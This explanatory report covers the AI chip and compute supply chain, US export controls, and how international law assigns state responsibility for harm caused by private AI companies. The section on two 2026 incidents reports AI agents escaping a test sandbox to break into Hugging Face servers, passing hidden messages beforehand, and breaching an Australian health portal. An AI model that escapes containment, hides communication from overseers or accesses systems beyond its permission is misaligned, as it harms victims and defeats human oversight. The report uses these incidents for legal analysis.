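# Which states must control frontier AI, cloud computing and AI chips: legal tools and gaps

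## The AI supply chain and the states that can control it

Frontier models are the AI models at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. Building one takes very large amounts of computing power ("compute"), which is supplied by an industrial chain that runs through the United States, the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and the countries that host data centres. No treaty or statute divides control of this chain among states. Governments have used the legal powers they happened to have, such as export licences for machines, building permits and conditions on selling to local customers. How much control these powers give depends first on where the work happens and which firms do it.

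### From chip design to release

American companies design most AI chips, the processors built for the parallel arithmetic used to train and run models. Nvidia alone accounted for over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use at the end of 2025, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. That share may have slipped since, because Broadcom, which supplies the chips that Google designs for itself, doubled the computing power it shipped between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Amazon and AMD, also American, hold smaller shares. China's main designer is Huawei. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* projects that Huawei's 2026 output will be less than 4% of Nvidia's, measured in computing power.

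Most of these designers outsource manufacturing to factories that need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which etch features smaller than a virus onto silicon. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes these machines, so the country matters greatly to the supply chain even though it has no large AI chip designer. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) lists other inputs from a wider range of countries: wafers, photomasks and specialty gases from China, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and metals from places as far apart as Kazakhstan and South Africa.

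Fabrication is nearly as concentrated as lithography. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes almost every leading AI chip, mostly in Taiwan. Epoch AI estimates TSMC's share of the most advanced processes, which AI chips use, at about 90%. Its share of all contract chipmaking is lower. The market research firm TrendForce estimates it at 72.5% for the second quarter of 2026 (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026), and a rival firm puts it at 75% for the third (Lahiri, *What Is Going On with Taiwan Semiconductor Stock on Friday?*, 2026). TSMC is also investing in plants in Arizona, Japan and Germany. Lahiri reports that the Arizona plant already makes Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so some of the fabrication that once fell largely under Taiwan's law now happens in the United States.

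Packaging joins the finished logic chip to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which come mostly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. TSMC also does the packaging, using CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). Epoch AI found that in 2025 the four largest US designers took more than 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12% of its advanced logic chips. A control on packaging or memory would therefore affect almost only AI chips, while a control on advanced fabrication would mostly affect phones and other products.

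Assemblers then mount the chips in servers. Taiwanese contract manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta do much of this work, alongside US brands such as Dell and Supermicro. Customs records become less reliable from this point on. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

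The servers go into data centres, and the state where a data centre stands is its host state. Epoch AI estimates from customs and production data that about 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The world's largest AI data centre is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7% of Colossus 2's capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN telecommunications agency ITU, counts 32 countries with data centres that can support advanced AI development and more than 150 with none.

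Data centre owners can rent out their chips, a business usually called cloud computing. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) uses the broader term "compute providers" to include companies that supply mainly their own AI teams. According to Epoch AI, five US firms (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). That figure excludes smuggled chips and any capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad, so it understates the compute they can use.

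The companies that train frontier models may own very little hardware. OpenAI was probably the largest user of AI computing power at the end of 2025, with the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to the median estimate in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their computing power, while Google DeepMind uses its parent company's hardware. DeepMind has its head office in London and its ultimate parent in California, so both Britain and the United States count as its home state. The United States and China account for nearly all the estimated training compute of frontier models in Epoch AI's database, according to Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*.

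Release is the last step and the hardest to stop at a border. A developer can keep the model on servers and sell access over the internet, which lets it cut customers off. Or it can publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but then nobody can recall the copies. A state with a large market has some leverage over a foreign developer that wants to sell there, even if the developer has no chips, servers or employees on the state's territory. The European Union is the usual example.

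### Measuring chips and training runs

Rules for chips and rules for models use different units. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic operation, such as one multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP a developer spends on a whole training run, for example 10^25. FLOP per second measures speed. The two are easy to confuse, and Bernabei and colleagues mistakenly describe the European Union's training-compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP as operations per second.

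For chips, US export controls use total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The formula includes the bit length because, as Epoch AI explains, halving the precision roughly doubles the number of operations per second. An H100 working in 8-bit numbers therefore has about the same TPP. Without the bit length, a chip's rating would depend on the number format its seller chose to quote.

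Exporters calculate the TPP of a group of chips by adding up the TPP of each one, according to US licence instructions reprinted on CustomsMobile. A US rule of November 2026 restricts remote access for Chinese-headquartered firms above 12 million TPP, or about 758 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives a rounder figure of 750.

TPP measures chips' rated performance, while training compute also depends on how long they run. At their full rated speed, 758 H100s would need about 154 days to perform 10^25 operations, and 10,000 would need about 12. Real training runs take longer because they fall well short of the rated speed. A rule based on TPP can apply on the day the chips arrive, but one based on training compute applies only when a developer has done the training or at least planned it. Somebody also has to know how long the chips ran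 and for whom.

### What a control responsibility is

A control responsibility is a state's legal duty to authorise, monitor or stop a defined activity in the AI supply chain. What the duty requires depends on the answers to five questions.

1. Who owes it? It may be the exporting state, whose law governs the sale abroad of a chip, machine or technology, or it may be the host state or the home state.
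2. Over what? The object can be a lithography machine, a chip, a building full of servers, a rental contract, a training run or a finished model.
3. What must the state do? Issuing a licence beforehand is a heavier task than keeping a register, and stopping a training run in progress is heavier still.
4. What triggers the duty? Common triggers are a quantity (TPP or FLOP), a destination, or the identity of the customer or its owner.
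5. Who checks?

A loose answer to any one of these questions can make the duty ineffective. Suppose a treaty required every host state to license data centres above 12 million TPP. If the treaty counted each building separately, an operator could avoid needing a licence by splitting its chips between two buildings. If nobody outside the host government reviewed the licences, a government eager for investment could approve every application.

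A compute provider can check its customers, the state can check the provider, and another state or an international body can check the state, which is what specialists call verification. Heim and colleagues argue for starting with providers, which could secure the infrastructure, keep records, verify what customers do and, in some cases, cut them off. A provider can probably use billing records and basic data on hardware use to tell a large training run from ordinary use of a model and to measure the compute the run consumed. It cannot see what data the customer trained on, or whether the customer ran a particular safety test, without access to the customer's code and data. Heim and colleagues concede that many countries would need to adopt the scheme, since AI work could otherwise move to places with weaker oversight.

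A state can have the power to control part of the AI supply chain without having a duty to use it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, can refuse a licence for an Nvidia chip, and the exporter must then keep the chip at home. But outside special cases such as a UN embargo, no foreign government has an obvious right to insist that BIS refuse. States exercise much of the present control over the chain for their own reasons and can stop doing so.

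### Which state may claim jurisdiction

A state can regulate an activity only if it has some legal claim over it, which international lawyers call jurisdiction. They separate the power to make rules from the power to enforce them. A state may pass a law about conduct abroad, for example, but it may not send inspectors into a foreign data centre without the host state's consent.

Territory is the least disputed legal basis for control. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins argue in *Compute North vs. Compute South* that states with AI compute on their territory are better placed to impose rules on AI systems, because laws about infrastructure abroad are hard to enforce and other states may contest them. The argument is legally sound, but in practice a host state that imports all its chips also depends on the exporting state, which can withhold further shipments. If the United States stopped licensing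 chip exports to Malaysia, for example, Malaysia could still close a data centre in Johor but couldn't replace the chips inside it.

The second ground is nationality, which allows a state to regulate its own citizens and companies when they act abroad. A company's nationality can be hard to determine because a subsidiary in one country can belong to a parent in another. US export law also uses headquarters to decide which foreign customers fall under its chip licence rule. Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) explains that chips sold to a subsidiary of a Chinese-headquartered company need a licence even if the subsidiary operates outside China. The same test applies to companies headquartered anywhere in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which also includes Russia, Iran and North Korea. The United States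 bases its jurisdiction in these cases on the chip, and the customer's headquarters determines only whether the licence rule applies.

A third ground, effects, lets a state regulate conduct abroad that causes substantial harm at home. States disagree about how large and how direct the harm must be. The European Union's claim over a foreign model falls between the effects and territorial grounds, because the developer may train the model elsewhere but offers it to customers inside the Union.

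The United States relies heavily on a fourth ground, the origin of the item. Under its foreign direct product rules, US export law can cover a chip that has never been in the United States if the foreign factory that made it used certain US technology, software or equipment. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) widened these rules. Origin is the most contested of the grounds. When the United States tried in 1982 to stop European firms from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline, the European Community objected that goods and technology have no nationality.

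The grounds for jurisdiction overlap, and international law has no fixed order of priority among them. Taiwan, for example, could have blocked the export of an H100 chip that now sits in a rented data centre. The United States claims jurisdiction over the same chip because it contains US technology, the host state because the chip is on its territory, and the home state of the data-centre company because the company owns it. Some of these claims apply only at one moment, such as export, while others last as long as the chip runs. Overlapping claims can produce conflicting orders, with one state demanding customer records that another forbids the company to hand over. They can also leave the chip unsupervised if each government assumes that another is supervising it.

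### A case to keep in mind

A US company designs an AI chip. TSMC makes it in Taiwan on a Dutch machine. A Singapore company installs the chip, with many others, in a data centre in Malaysia and rents them to a Chinese-owned firm. The firm trains a model on them and offers the model to customers in Europe.

National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of AI chips in the early 2020s as BIS tightened its controls on China. It also reports that Chinese-headquartered companies that could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips appeared able to rent them in data centres elsewhere.

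Six states and the European Union have some connection to the case. The Singapore company may not know who owns its customer. The Malaysian authorities may know how much electricity the building uses but nothing about the training run. The firm's European customers may never learn where it trained the model. Which of these governments has a duty to act, and at what point in the supply chain?

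## What international law already requires of states

General international law binds every state, including those that have signed no treaty on AI. Under this law, a private company's conduct can make a state legally responsible in two ways. The first is attribution, where the company's act counts as the state's own and the state is responsible for all of it. If the act is not attributable, the state may still have breached its duty of due diligence, which requires it to take reasonable steps to prevent harm to other states. In that case, it is responsible only for its own failure to act.

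### When a company's act counts as the state's

The rules for attributing conduct to a state come from the articles on state responsibility that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments treat most of them as customary law, the unwritten law formed by what states do and accept as binding. A claimant must prove that the conduct is attributable to the state and that it breached one of the state's obligations.

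Under Article 4, a state is responsible for the conduct of its organs, from ministries and courts to town mayors. BIS is an organ of the United States, so its decision to license a chip export is an act of the United States, but the buyer's later use of the chip is not.

Article 5 extends the rule to bodies outside the state that hold public powers by law. The Commission's example is a railway company with its own police force. The state is responsible for how the company uses its police powers, but not for how it sells tickets. If a government authorized an AI laboratory by law to decide visa applications, Article 5 would cover the visa decisions but not the laboratory's commercial work.

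Article 8 covers private persons who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control, and most arguments about AI companies would depend on it. In the leading case, *Nicaragua* (1986), the International Court of Justice (ICJ) found that the United States had financed and supplied the contra rebels. It held, however, that the contras' abuses could not be attributed to the United States without proof that it had "effective control" of the operations in question. In 1999 the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal accepted a looser test, "overall control", in the *Tadić* case. That test still required the state to help plan and supervise military operations, as well as provide money and equipment. The Commission pointed out that the tribunal was dealing with individual criminal guilt, and the ICJ kept to its own test in 2007.

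State ownership alone is also not enough to attribute a company's conduct to the state. When a state-owned Iranian oil company seized property, an arbitral tribunal declined to attribute the seizure to Iran because there was no proof that the government had used its ownership to direct it. By the same reasoning, a harmful act by a laboratory or cloud company would not be attributed to a government that holds shares in it, unless the government used those shares to bring about the act.

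Under Article 11, a state can also become responsible for private conduct afterwards by adopting it as its own. The militants who seized the US embassy in Tehran in 1979 may at first have acted privately, but Iran's leaders then endorsed the occupation and decided to prolong it, which made it Iran's own act. Verbal approval is normally not enough, so a government that only praised a laboratory for hacking a rival state would probably not have adopted the hack.

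A private laboratory that trains and tests models for its own business therefore falls outside all of these articles. It may need the government's permits and want its contracts, but it depends on the government less than the contras depended on the United States.

The answer changes if a government agency runs the model itself. Under Article 7, a state remains responsible even if its organ exceeded its authority or disobeyed orders. Marques, a researcher in law and cybersecurity, argues that a state deploying AI for cyber operations should be responsible for the consequences it could reasonably have foreseen, even if nobody can reconstruct why the system behaved as it did. Responsibility may also begin before deployment. *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* extends it to failures to ensure, during development or purchase, that a military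 system complies with international law.

### Where due diligence comes from

Due diligence is a standard of conduct, so a state that takes reasonable steps has complied even if the harm still occurs. A state that does nothing may be in breach even though a private company caused the damage. Schmid and Erceiş (2023) point out in *The Attribution of Omissions* that attribution in such cases is easier than many governments assume, because the conduct in question is the state's own omission.

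The classic case is *Corfu Channel*. In 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters. The ICJ could not establish who had laid the mines, but it held in 1949 that Albania must have known about them and should have warned the ships. It said every state has an obligation "not to allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts that violate other states' rights. The Court refused to presume knowledge merely because Albania controlled its own waters, but it let Britain prove knowledge by inference because Albania held the direct evidence. A state harmed by a foreign AI system would also need to be allowed to rely on inference, because the company would hold the logs.

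In *Trail Smelter* (1941), a tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a private company's smelter in British Columbia that damaged land in Washington State. It limited this responsibility to cases "of serious consequence" with "clear and convincing evidence" of injury.

In *Pulp Mills* (2010), Argentina sued Uruguay over a mill on the river they share. The ICJ said that preventing harm is a customary rule that originates in due diligence, and held that a state must supervise private operators and assess an industrial project's likely effects across the border. It found that Uruguay had breached its duty to notify and consult, but that Argentina had not proved that Uruguay failed to take reasonable care against pollution.

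The International Law Commission (2007) also published a set of articles on preventing harm across borders. They come closer to a control responsibility than anything in the case law, because they require the state where a hazardous activity takes place to authorise it in advance, have its risks assessed and notify the states it could affect. They cover a low probability of disaster as well as a high probability of significant harm, which suits the risks that people associate with frontier models. But they apply only to harm through an activity's "physical consequences", so they would not cover an AI agent that copies government files. They might cover an agent that opened the gates of a dam, though no court has had to decide this.

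The most recent source is the International Court of Justice's *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (2025), a unanimous but non-binding advisory opinion. Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict* explains that states owe the duty to prevent significant harm to the climate system to the international community as a whole. According to Hausfeld's *The ICJ Advisory Opinion*, the Court distinguished private emissions from state conduct but held that a state can be responsible for failing to regulate those emissions with due diligence. That reasoning extends easily to AI companies, but the underlying duty does not, because the Court derived it from environmental law and climate treaties.

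### Knowledge, capacity and foreseeability

How much a state must do depends heavily on what it knows. *Unpacking due diligence in cyberspace (2023)* distinguishes actual knowledge, such as that gained from a victim's warning, from constructive knowledge, or what the state should have known from the information available to it. New Zealand accepts only actual knowledge as the basis for any binding duty. The Czech Republic, Norway, Romania, Sweden and Switzerland also accept constructive knowledge. This arguably obliges a government to make at least basic enquiries when a problem is public or has happened before.

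How much a state must do depends on its capacity. According to the American Society of International Law (ASIL), the climate opinion ties due diligence under the Paris Agreement to each state's responsibilities and capabilities. In cyberspace, a poor state might meet the minimum by naming a few officials whom other governments can contact, while a rich one would have to do much more. Lawyers disagree about whether a state must also pass laws to give itself the powers it lacks. This matters a great deal for AI because a government without reporting rules for data centres or laboratories can truthfully say that it knew nothing.

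A claimant who relies on constructive knowledge has to show that the danger was foreseeable, meaning that a reasonable government would have seen it while it could still act. Marques applies this test to systems that a state deploys itself. Applying it to a state that only failed to regulate someone else's system goes a step further, and foreseeability would be harder to prove because the government had less information. Proving it should get easier as more incidents become public.

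### Does the duty bind states in cyberspace?

Governments disagree about whether due diligence is binding law for harm done through computer networks. UN expert groups agreed in 2015 and again in 2021 that states "should not knowingly allow" others to use their territory for wrongful cyber acts, but the word "should" makes this a voluntary norm.

By 2023 more than 25 states had gone further and referred to a binding obligation, according to *Unpacking due diligence in cyberspace*. They included France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Estonia and Costa Rica. Argentina and Israel rejected a binding rule for now. The United States and the United Kingdom said state practice was not sufficient to establish one, New Zealand was not yet convinced, and Canada reserved its position. The division matters for AI because the United States is home to most frontier developers and most of the world's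 AI compute.

The Tallinn Manual 2.0 (2017), an influential restatement by an international group of legal experts, agrees with the states that consider the duty binding. Its Rules 6 and 7 require a state to act against cyber operations from its territory that violate another state's rights and have "serious adverse consequences". The experts accepted that the duty applies even if the state did not know about an operation but should have. But they limited the duty to stopping operations, and did not require states to prevent them or monitor networks. Even the manual's version would therefore not oblige a government to inspect a laboratory's containment before a test.

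The case law gives reasonable grounds to deny that states have a general duty of due diligence. In *Corfu Channel*, Albania conceded that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used to violate other states' rights, so the International Court of Justice (ICJ) never heard argument on the principle. *Pulp Mills* was about the environment. In the 2007 *Bosnia Genocide* case, the ICJ expressly declined to decide whether states have a general duty to prevent others from violating international law. On this view, due diligence binds states only as part of some other rule, and nobody has shown that such a rule covers cyberspace. Critics also worry that disputes over a vague binding duty could escalate, because a state that believes another has breached it may take countermeasures. Authoritarian governments could also use an obligation to monitor networks as an excuse for surveillance.

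Supporters of a binding duty can reply that without one, a victim has no legal claim when the attacker is private and the government of the country it operates from does nothing. In practice the two sides are closer than their formal positions suggest, since the United States accepts that a state notified of harmful activity on its territory "must take reasonable steps" against it. They still disagree about what, if anything, a state must do before it is notified, which is when AI regulation would have to work.

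Mackenzie-Gray Scott (2021), in *Due diligence as a secondary rule of general international law*, proposes adding due diligence to the general law on when a state is responsible for what private actors do, which would avoid the need for a separate rule. Most lawyers treat due diligence as part of the particular obligations states owe, and the 2001 articles on state responsibility contain no provision on it. States have not taken up the proposal.

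Luo's *From Compute to Coercion* (2026) examines how a state could carry out the duty where it applies, without addressing the duty's legal status. Like Heim and colleagues, Luo proposes regulating compute providers. The rules would become stricter with the severity and likelihood of harm, and with the provider's knowledge, control over the infrastructure, available means and leverage over the customer. Due diligence under international law would remain the state's obligation, and providers would owe their duties under national law. The proposal is a sensible way to turn "reasonable steps" into something an official could enforce, but a government that denies the duty has no legal reason to adopt it.

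### Two incidents in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, during an internal test (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). The agents escaped an environment meant to keep them off the internet and ran code on Hugging Face's servers between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July and informed Hugging Face the next day, according to Avcioglu's *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (2026).

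On these facts, the intrusion would not be attributable to the United States. OpenAI has said that it neither instructed nor foresaw the agents' conduct, according to HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox, who reports and who answers* (2026). A claimant would need evidence that a US agency had ordered or controlled the intrusion, and a company's test of its own models is not such evidence.

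A due diligence claim faces a more basic problem, because an American company's agents mainly harmed another American company, New York-based Hugging Face, and international law gives no state a claim against itself. Another state could complain only of an injury to its own rights, for instance if the agents had broken into servers on its territory. It would also have to prove what the US government knew. Mondaq's *When AI becomes the hacker* notes that Hugging Face had told law enforcement about the intrusion before anybody had identified OpenAI as the source, so the authorities could have known of the attack without knowing where it came from.

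Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months leading up to Hugging Face*, reported that OpenAI's agents had been exchanging hidden messages long before the break-in. That bears on what OpenAI should have foreseen, but it would count against the United States only if officials had known of the messages or should have asked.

Australia's case is a better test, because the victim was a government. On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a Services Australia statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public data. Services Australia is the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the dates from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August but did not email the agency until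 10 September. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* puts the delay at 84 days and reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese warned of legal consequences. The Tribune's *In world’s 1st, AI agent hacks Australian health portal* reports that Albanese took the complaint to OpenAI's chief executive. He also criticised the company for taking too long to reveal the breach, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026).

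Suppose Australia brought a claim against the United States instead. Attribution would fail for the same reason as before, so the claim would have to be that the US government did not take reasonable steps to control a dangerous activity. Australia would have to prove several things:

- **A binding duty.** The United States denies that one exists, and Australia's own 2020 statement speaks only of what a state should do when it is aware of a wrongful act.
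- **A violation of its rights.** Entering a government server without permission is a fair candidate, though states disagree about when an intrusion that damages nothing violates sovereignty.
- **Serious harm, on the Tallinn experts' test.** OpenAI says the agent saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and found no evidence of access to patient records. This is probably too little.
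- **Knowledge.** OpenAI itself identified the breach only in August, so actual knowledge in Washington in June is very unlikely. Australia would have to argue that officials should have foreseen it. The Hugging Face incident doesn't help, because it came a month later.
- **A reasonable step that the United States failed to take.** Australia could point to containment standards for risky tests or compulsory incident reports, but on the Tallinn experts' view a state need not take preventive measures at all.

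To win compensation, Australia would also need to show a sufficiently direct causal link between the missing measure and the damage, and to find a court with jurisdiction. The United States ended its general acceptance of the ICJ's jurisdiction in the 1980s, so the ICJ could hear the case only if the United States consented or was bound by a treaty that covered the dispute.

The claim is weak on these facts, mostly because nobody told a government until there was nothing left to stop. It would be stronger for a similar breach today, because no US official could now say that an agent escaping from a laboratory's test was unforeseeable. If the test had run on servers outside the United States, the host state would face the same claim, and it would probably have known even less than the US government did.

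### Why the duty does not divide the work

The difficulty would arise if the Chinese-owned firm's model, running on rented chips in the Malaysian data centre from the previous section, attacked a hospital network in a third country.

Malaysia, the host state, has the clearest duty, because the attack comes from its territory. It may also know the least about what the firm using the chips was doing. Singapore is the home state of the company that rents out the chips, and China may be the home state of the firm that uses them. Both states could demand information from their companies, but lawyers disagree about how far a state's duty of due diligence covers what its companies do abroad.

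The United States, as the exporting state, could have refused the chips altogether, but the harm did not start on its territory. The Commission's Article 16 makes a state responsible for knowingly helping another *state* to commit a wrongful act, which does not cover the sale of chips to a private firm. The ICJ's climate opinion gives the victim some help, because it lists fossil-fuel exploration licences among the measures that could breach a state's duty. But exploration takes place under the licensing state's own jurisdiction, while a chip licence concerns what somebody else may do later in another country.

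Several states can be in breach at once. Hausfeld notes that under the climate opinion an injured state may proceed separately against every state whose acts or omissions contributed to the harm. This helps the injured state after the harm has occurred, but it does not establish beforehand which state should check the customer or monitor the training run. Each government can reasonably argue that another knew more or was better able to act, and the standard of reasonable steps does not specify which must act first.

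## Export licences for AI chips and chipmaking machines

The exporting state decides whether to grant an export licence before a chip reaches another state's territory, and the seller may not ship until it has an answer. The United States does most of this licensing under the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS writes and enforces. Companies that ship without a required licence risk large fines, and people who do so wilfully risk prison. The legal duties fall on companies, and the US government can relax them at its discretion, as it did for some sales to China in January 2026.

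### How a licence duty attaches to a chip

The exporter first has to classify the chip. BIS publishes a list of sensitive items, in which AI chips have the entry 3A090 and the computers that contain them have 4A090. Two numbers decide whether a chip belongs under 3A090. One is its TPP and the other is its performance density:

performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimetres

The stricter half of the entry, 3A090.a, covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 if the density is at least 5.92. The less strict half starts at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or a TPP of 1,600 with a density of 3.2. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 and an area of 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of about 19, so it is far above every threshold.

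The density test exists because a buyer can wire many small chips together. BIS adopted it in October 2023, a year after the first controls. By then, according to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), it had learned that some chips not covered by the original controls could train models almost as well as the chips that were. Nvidia responded with the H20, a chip for the Chinese market with a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9, just under both of the lower thresholds. The Trump administration banned its sale to China anyway in April 2025, then reversed the ban a few months later.

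Any one of four facts about the sale of a listed chip can make a licence necessary. The simplest is the destination. The 2023 rule extended the licence requirement beyond China to the rest of Country Group D:5 and to groups D:1 and D:4, which include several Gulf states.

The second is the headquarters of the buyer or its ultimate parent, which BIS now reads broadly. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that this test covers any shipment "for" a company from a D:5 country or Macau, including when that company is the indirect purchaser or remotely uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. BIS says the rule has always meant this, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls that claim contestable for past deployments. If BIS is right, the sale to the Singapore company in the running example needed a licence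 from the start, provided the Chinese-owned firm was always going to rent most of the Malaysian data centre.

The third is the end use. A chip that could be sold to a Norwegian university without a licence needs one if the seller knows it will be used for a prohibited purpose. Since November 2026, these purposes have included large-scale remote access for Chinese companies. "Knowledge" in US export law includes awareness that such a use is highly probable, so a seller can't protect itself by not asking how the chip will be used.

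The last is the Entity List, on which BIS names particular companies. It added 13 Chinese organisations involved in AI chips in October 2023 and another 16 in January 2025, two of them listed under Singapore. The list works well against companies that are already known but badly against new ones, and BIS reports persistent evasion through intermediaries and shell companies.

For years BIS reviewed most licence applications to sell these chips to China with a presumption of denial. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for certain chips. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) identifies them as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X and lists the conditions: exporters must certify that their Chinese customers screen out military users, shipments may not exceed 50% of a chip's US sales, and the US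 Treasury collects a 25% tariff. Even with the cap, China could have bought nearly 900,000 H200-equivalent chips, about twice what its own factories were expected to make in 2026. Few of these sales seem to have happened, partly because Beijing told its companies to hold back from buying. Nvidia has since stopped selling H200s under the licences, as Eastland reported for Bloomberg on 4 December 2026.

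### How US law follows a chip made in Taiwan

These controls depend largely on the foreign direct product rule, which extends US export law to chips made in foreign factories. The rule covers a chip if it is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or if the plant that made it, or a major component of that plant, is itself such a product. BIS says that advanced chips cannot be made without US technology, software and tools. TSMC's factories use American equipment alongside Dutch lithography machines, so the second test covers everything those factories make.

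Under the advanced computing version of the rule, which applies to destinations worldwide, a chip subject to US law remains so after it is built into a foreign-made board or server, according to National Law Review (2026). The regulations cover re-exports and transfers within a country as well as exports, so the Singapore company in the example needs to consider US law when it buys the chips and again if it sells them to a buyer in Malaysia.

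BIS extended the same technique in December 2024 with a rule covering high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking equipment. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) counts eight new entries on the control list. The memory control applies to South Korean products. The equipment control claimed jurisdiction over much of the world's chipmaking machinery, but BIS exempted shipments from countries whose own controls it considered adequate. Those countries, which include the Netherlands and Japan, license their own exports.

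Origin has a major practical advantage as a legal basis for control. The factories cannot easily replace their American tools, so they comply even where their own government doubts the US claim to jurisdiction. This advantage lasts only while they depend on those tools.

### What foundries and packaging firms must check

A foundry makes chips to other companies' designs and may not know how powerful the finished product will be. BIS found that contracts can forbid the foundry to analyse a customer's design file, and that the file might not reveal the chip's performance anyway. BIS had told foundries to be suspicious of any chip with high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors, but then concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the limits. A customer could order dies just under that count and have a separate packaging firm combine them into a much more powerful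 product.

The January 2025 rule reversed the burden of proof. A foundry or packaging firm must presume that any logic chip made with 16/14-nanometre technology or better is a controlled AI chip, and must get a licence for it wherever it is going, unless it can rebut the presumption. The rule offered three ways to do so:

1. The designer is one that BIS has approved, or one that meets the conditions for "authorized" status. BIS named 33 approved designers at the start, including Nvidia, Apple and Taiwan's MediaTek.
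2. The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the D:5 countries, and confirms that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
3. One of 24 approved packaging firms gives the same confirmation.

Authorized status was meant for designers that BIS had not yet vetted. They had to be headquartered in Taiwan or in one of two groups of US partners, with no parent company in a D:5 country or Macau. They also had to let the foundry report on them to BIS every quarter. The foundry fills in a vetting form with questions such as whether the customer seems to be overpaying or the final destination is a freight forwarder. After 13 April 2026, a designer also had to apply for full approval, and its authorized status would lapse 180 days after the application.

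BIS chose foundries for this work because only a handful of companies can make such chips, while far more companies design or package them. In effect, TSMC now collects information about its customers for a foreign government, although most of the chips never enter the United States.

The November 2026 rule, in force since 19 November, removed the second and third routes for any designer that is, or whose ultimate parent is, in Country Groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, or in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Such a designer generally has to be approved or authorized, however modest its chip. The rule also requires a worldwide licence for the most capable chips of any designer that is neither approved nor authorized. Holland & Knight points out that Israeli designers cannot qualify as authorized, so those without approval faced immediate disruption.

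The 16/14-nanometre line is set at technology about ten years old, and it covers processors for phones, televisions and cars. *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) relays a Nikkei Asia report, which TSMC has not confirmed, that the company put shipments to Chinese and other designers on hold while it checked them. In South Korea the worry is that Samsung's foundry and local packaging firms will lose business that used to come through the third route, according to *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) in the trade paper Electronic Times. A rule that treats unknown designers as suspects has these drawbacks, but it is probably the only kind that works, since BIS had already asked foundries to spot suspicious orders and found that they could not.

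### The licence for five countries

The same November rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the destinations that need a licence for advanced chips. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) cites a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Holland & Knight also lists a licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, except for deals among preapproved companies.

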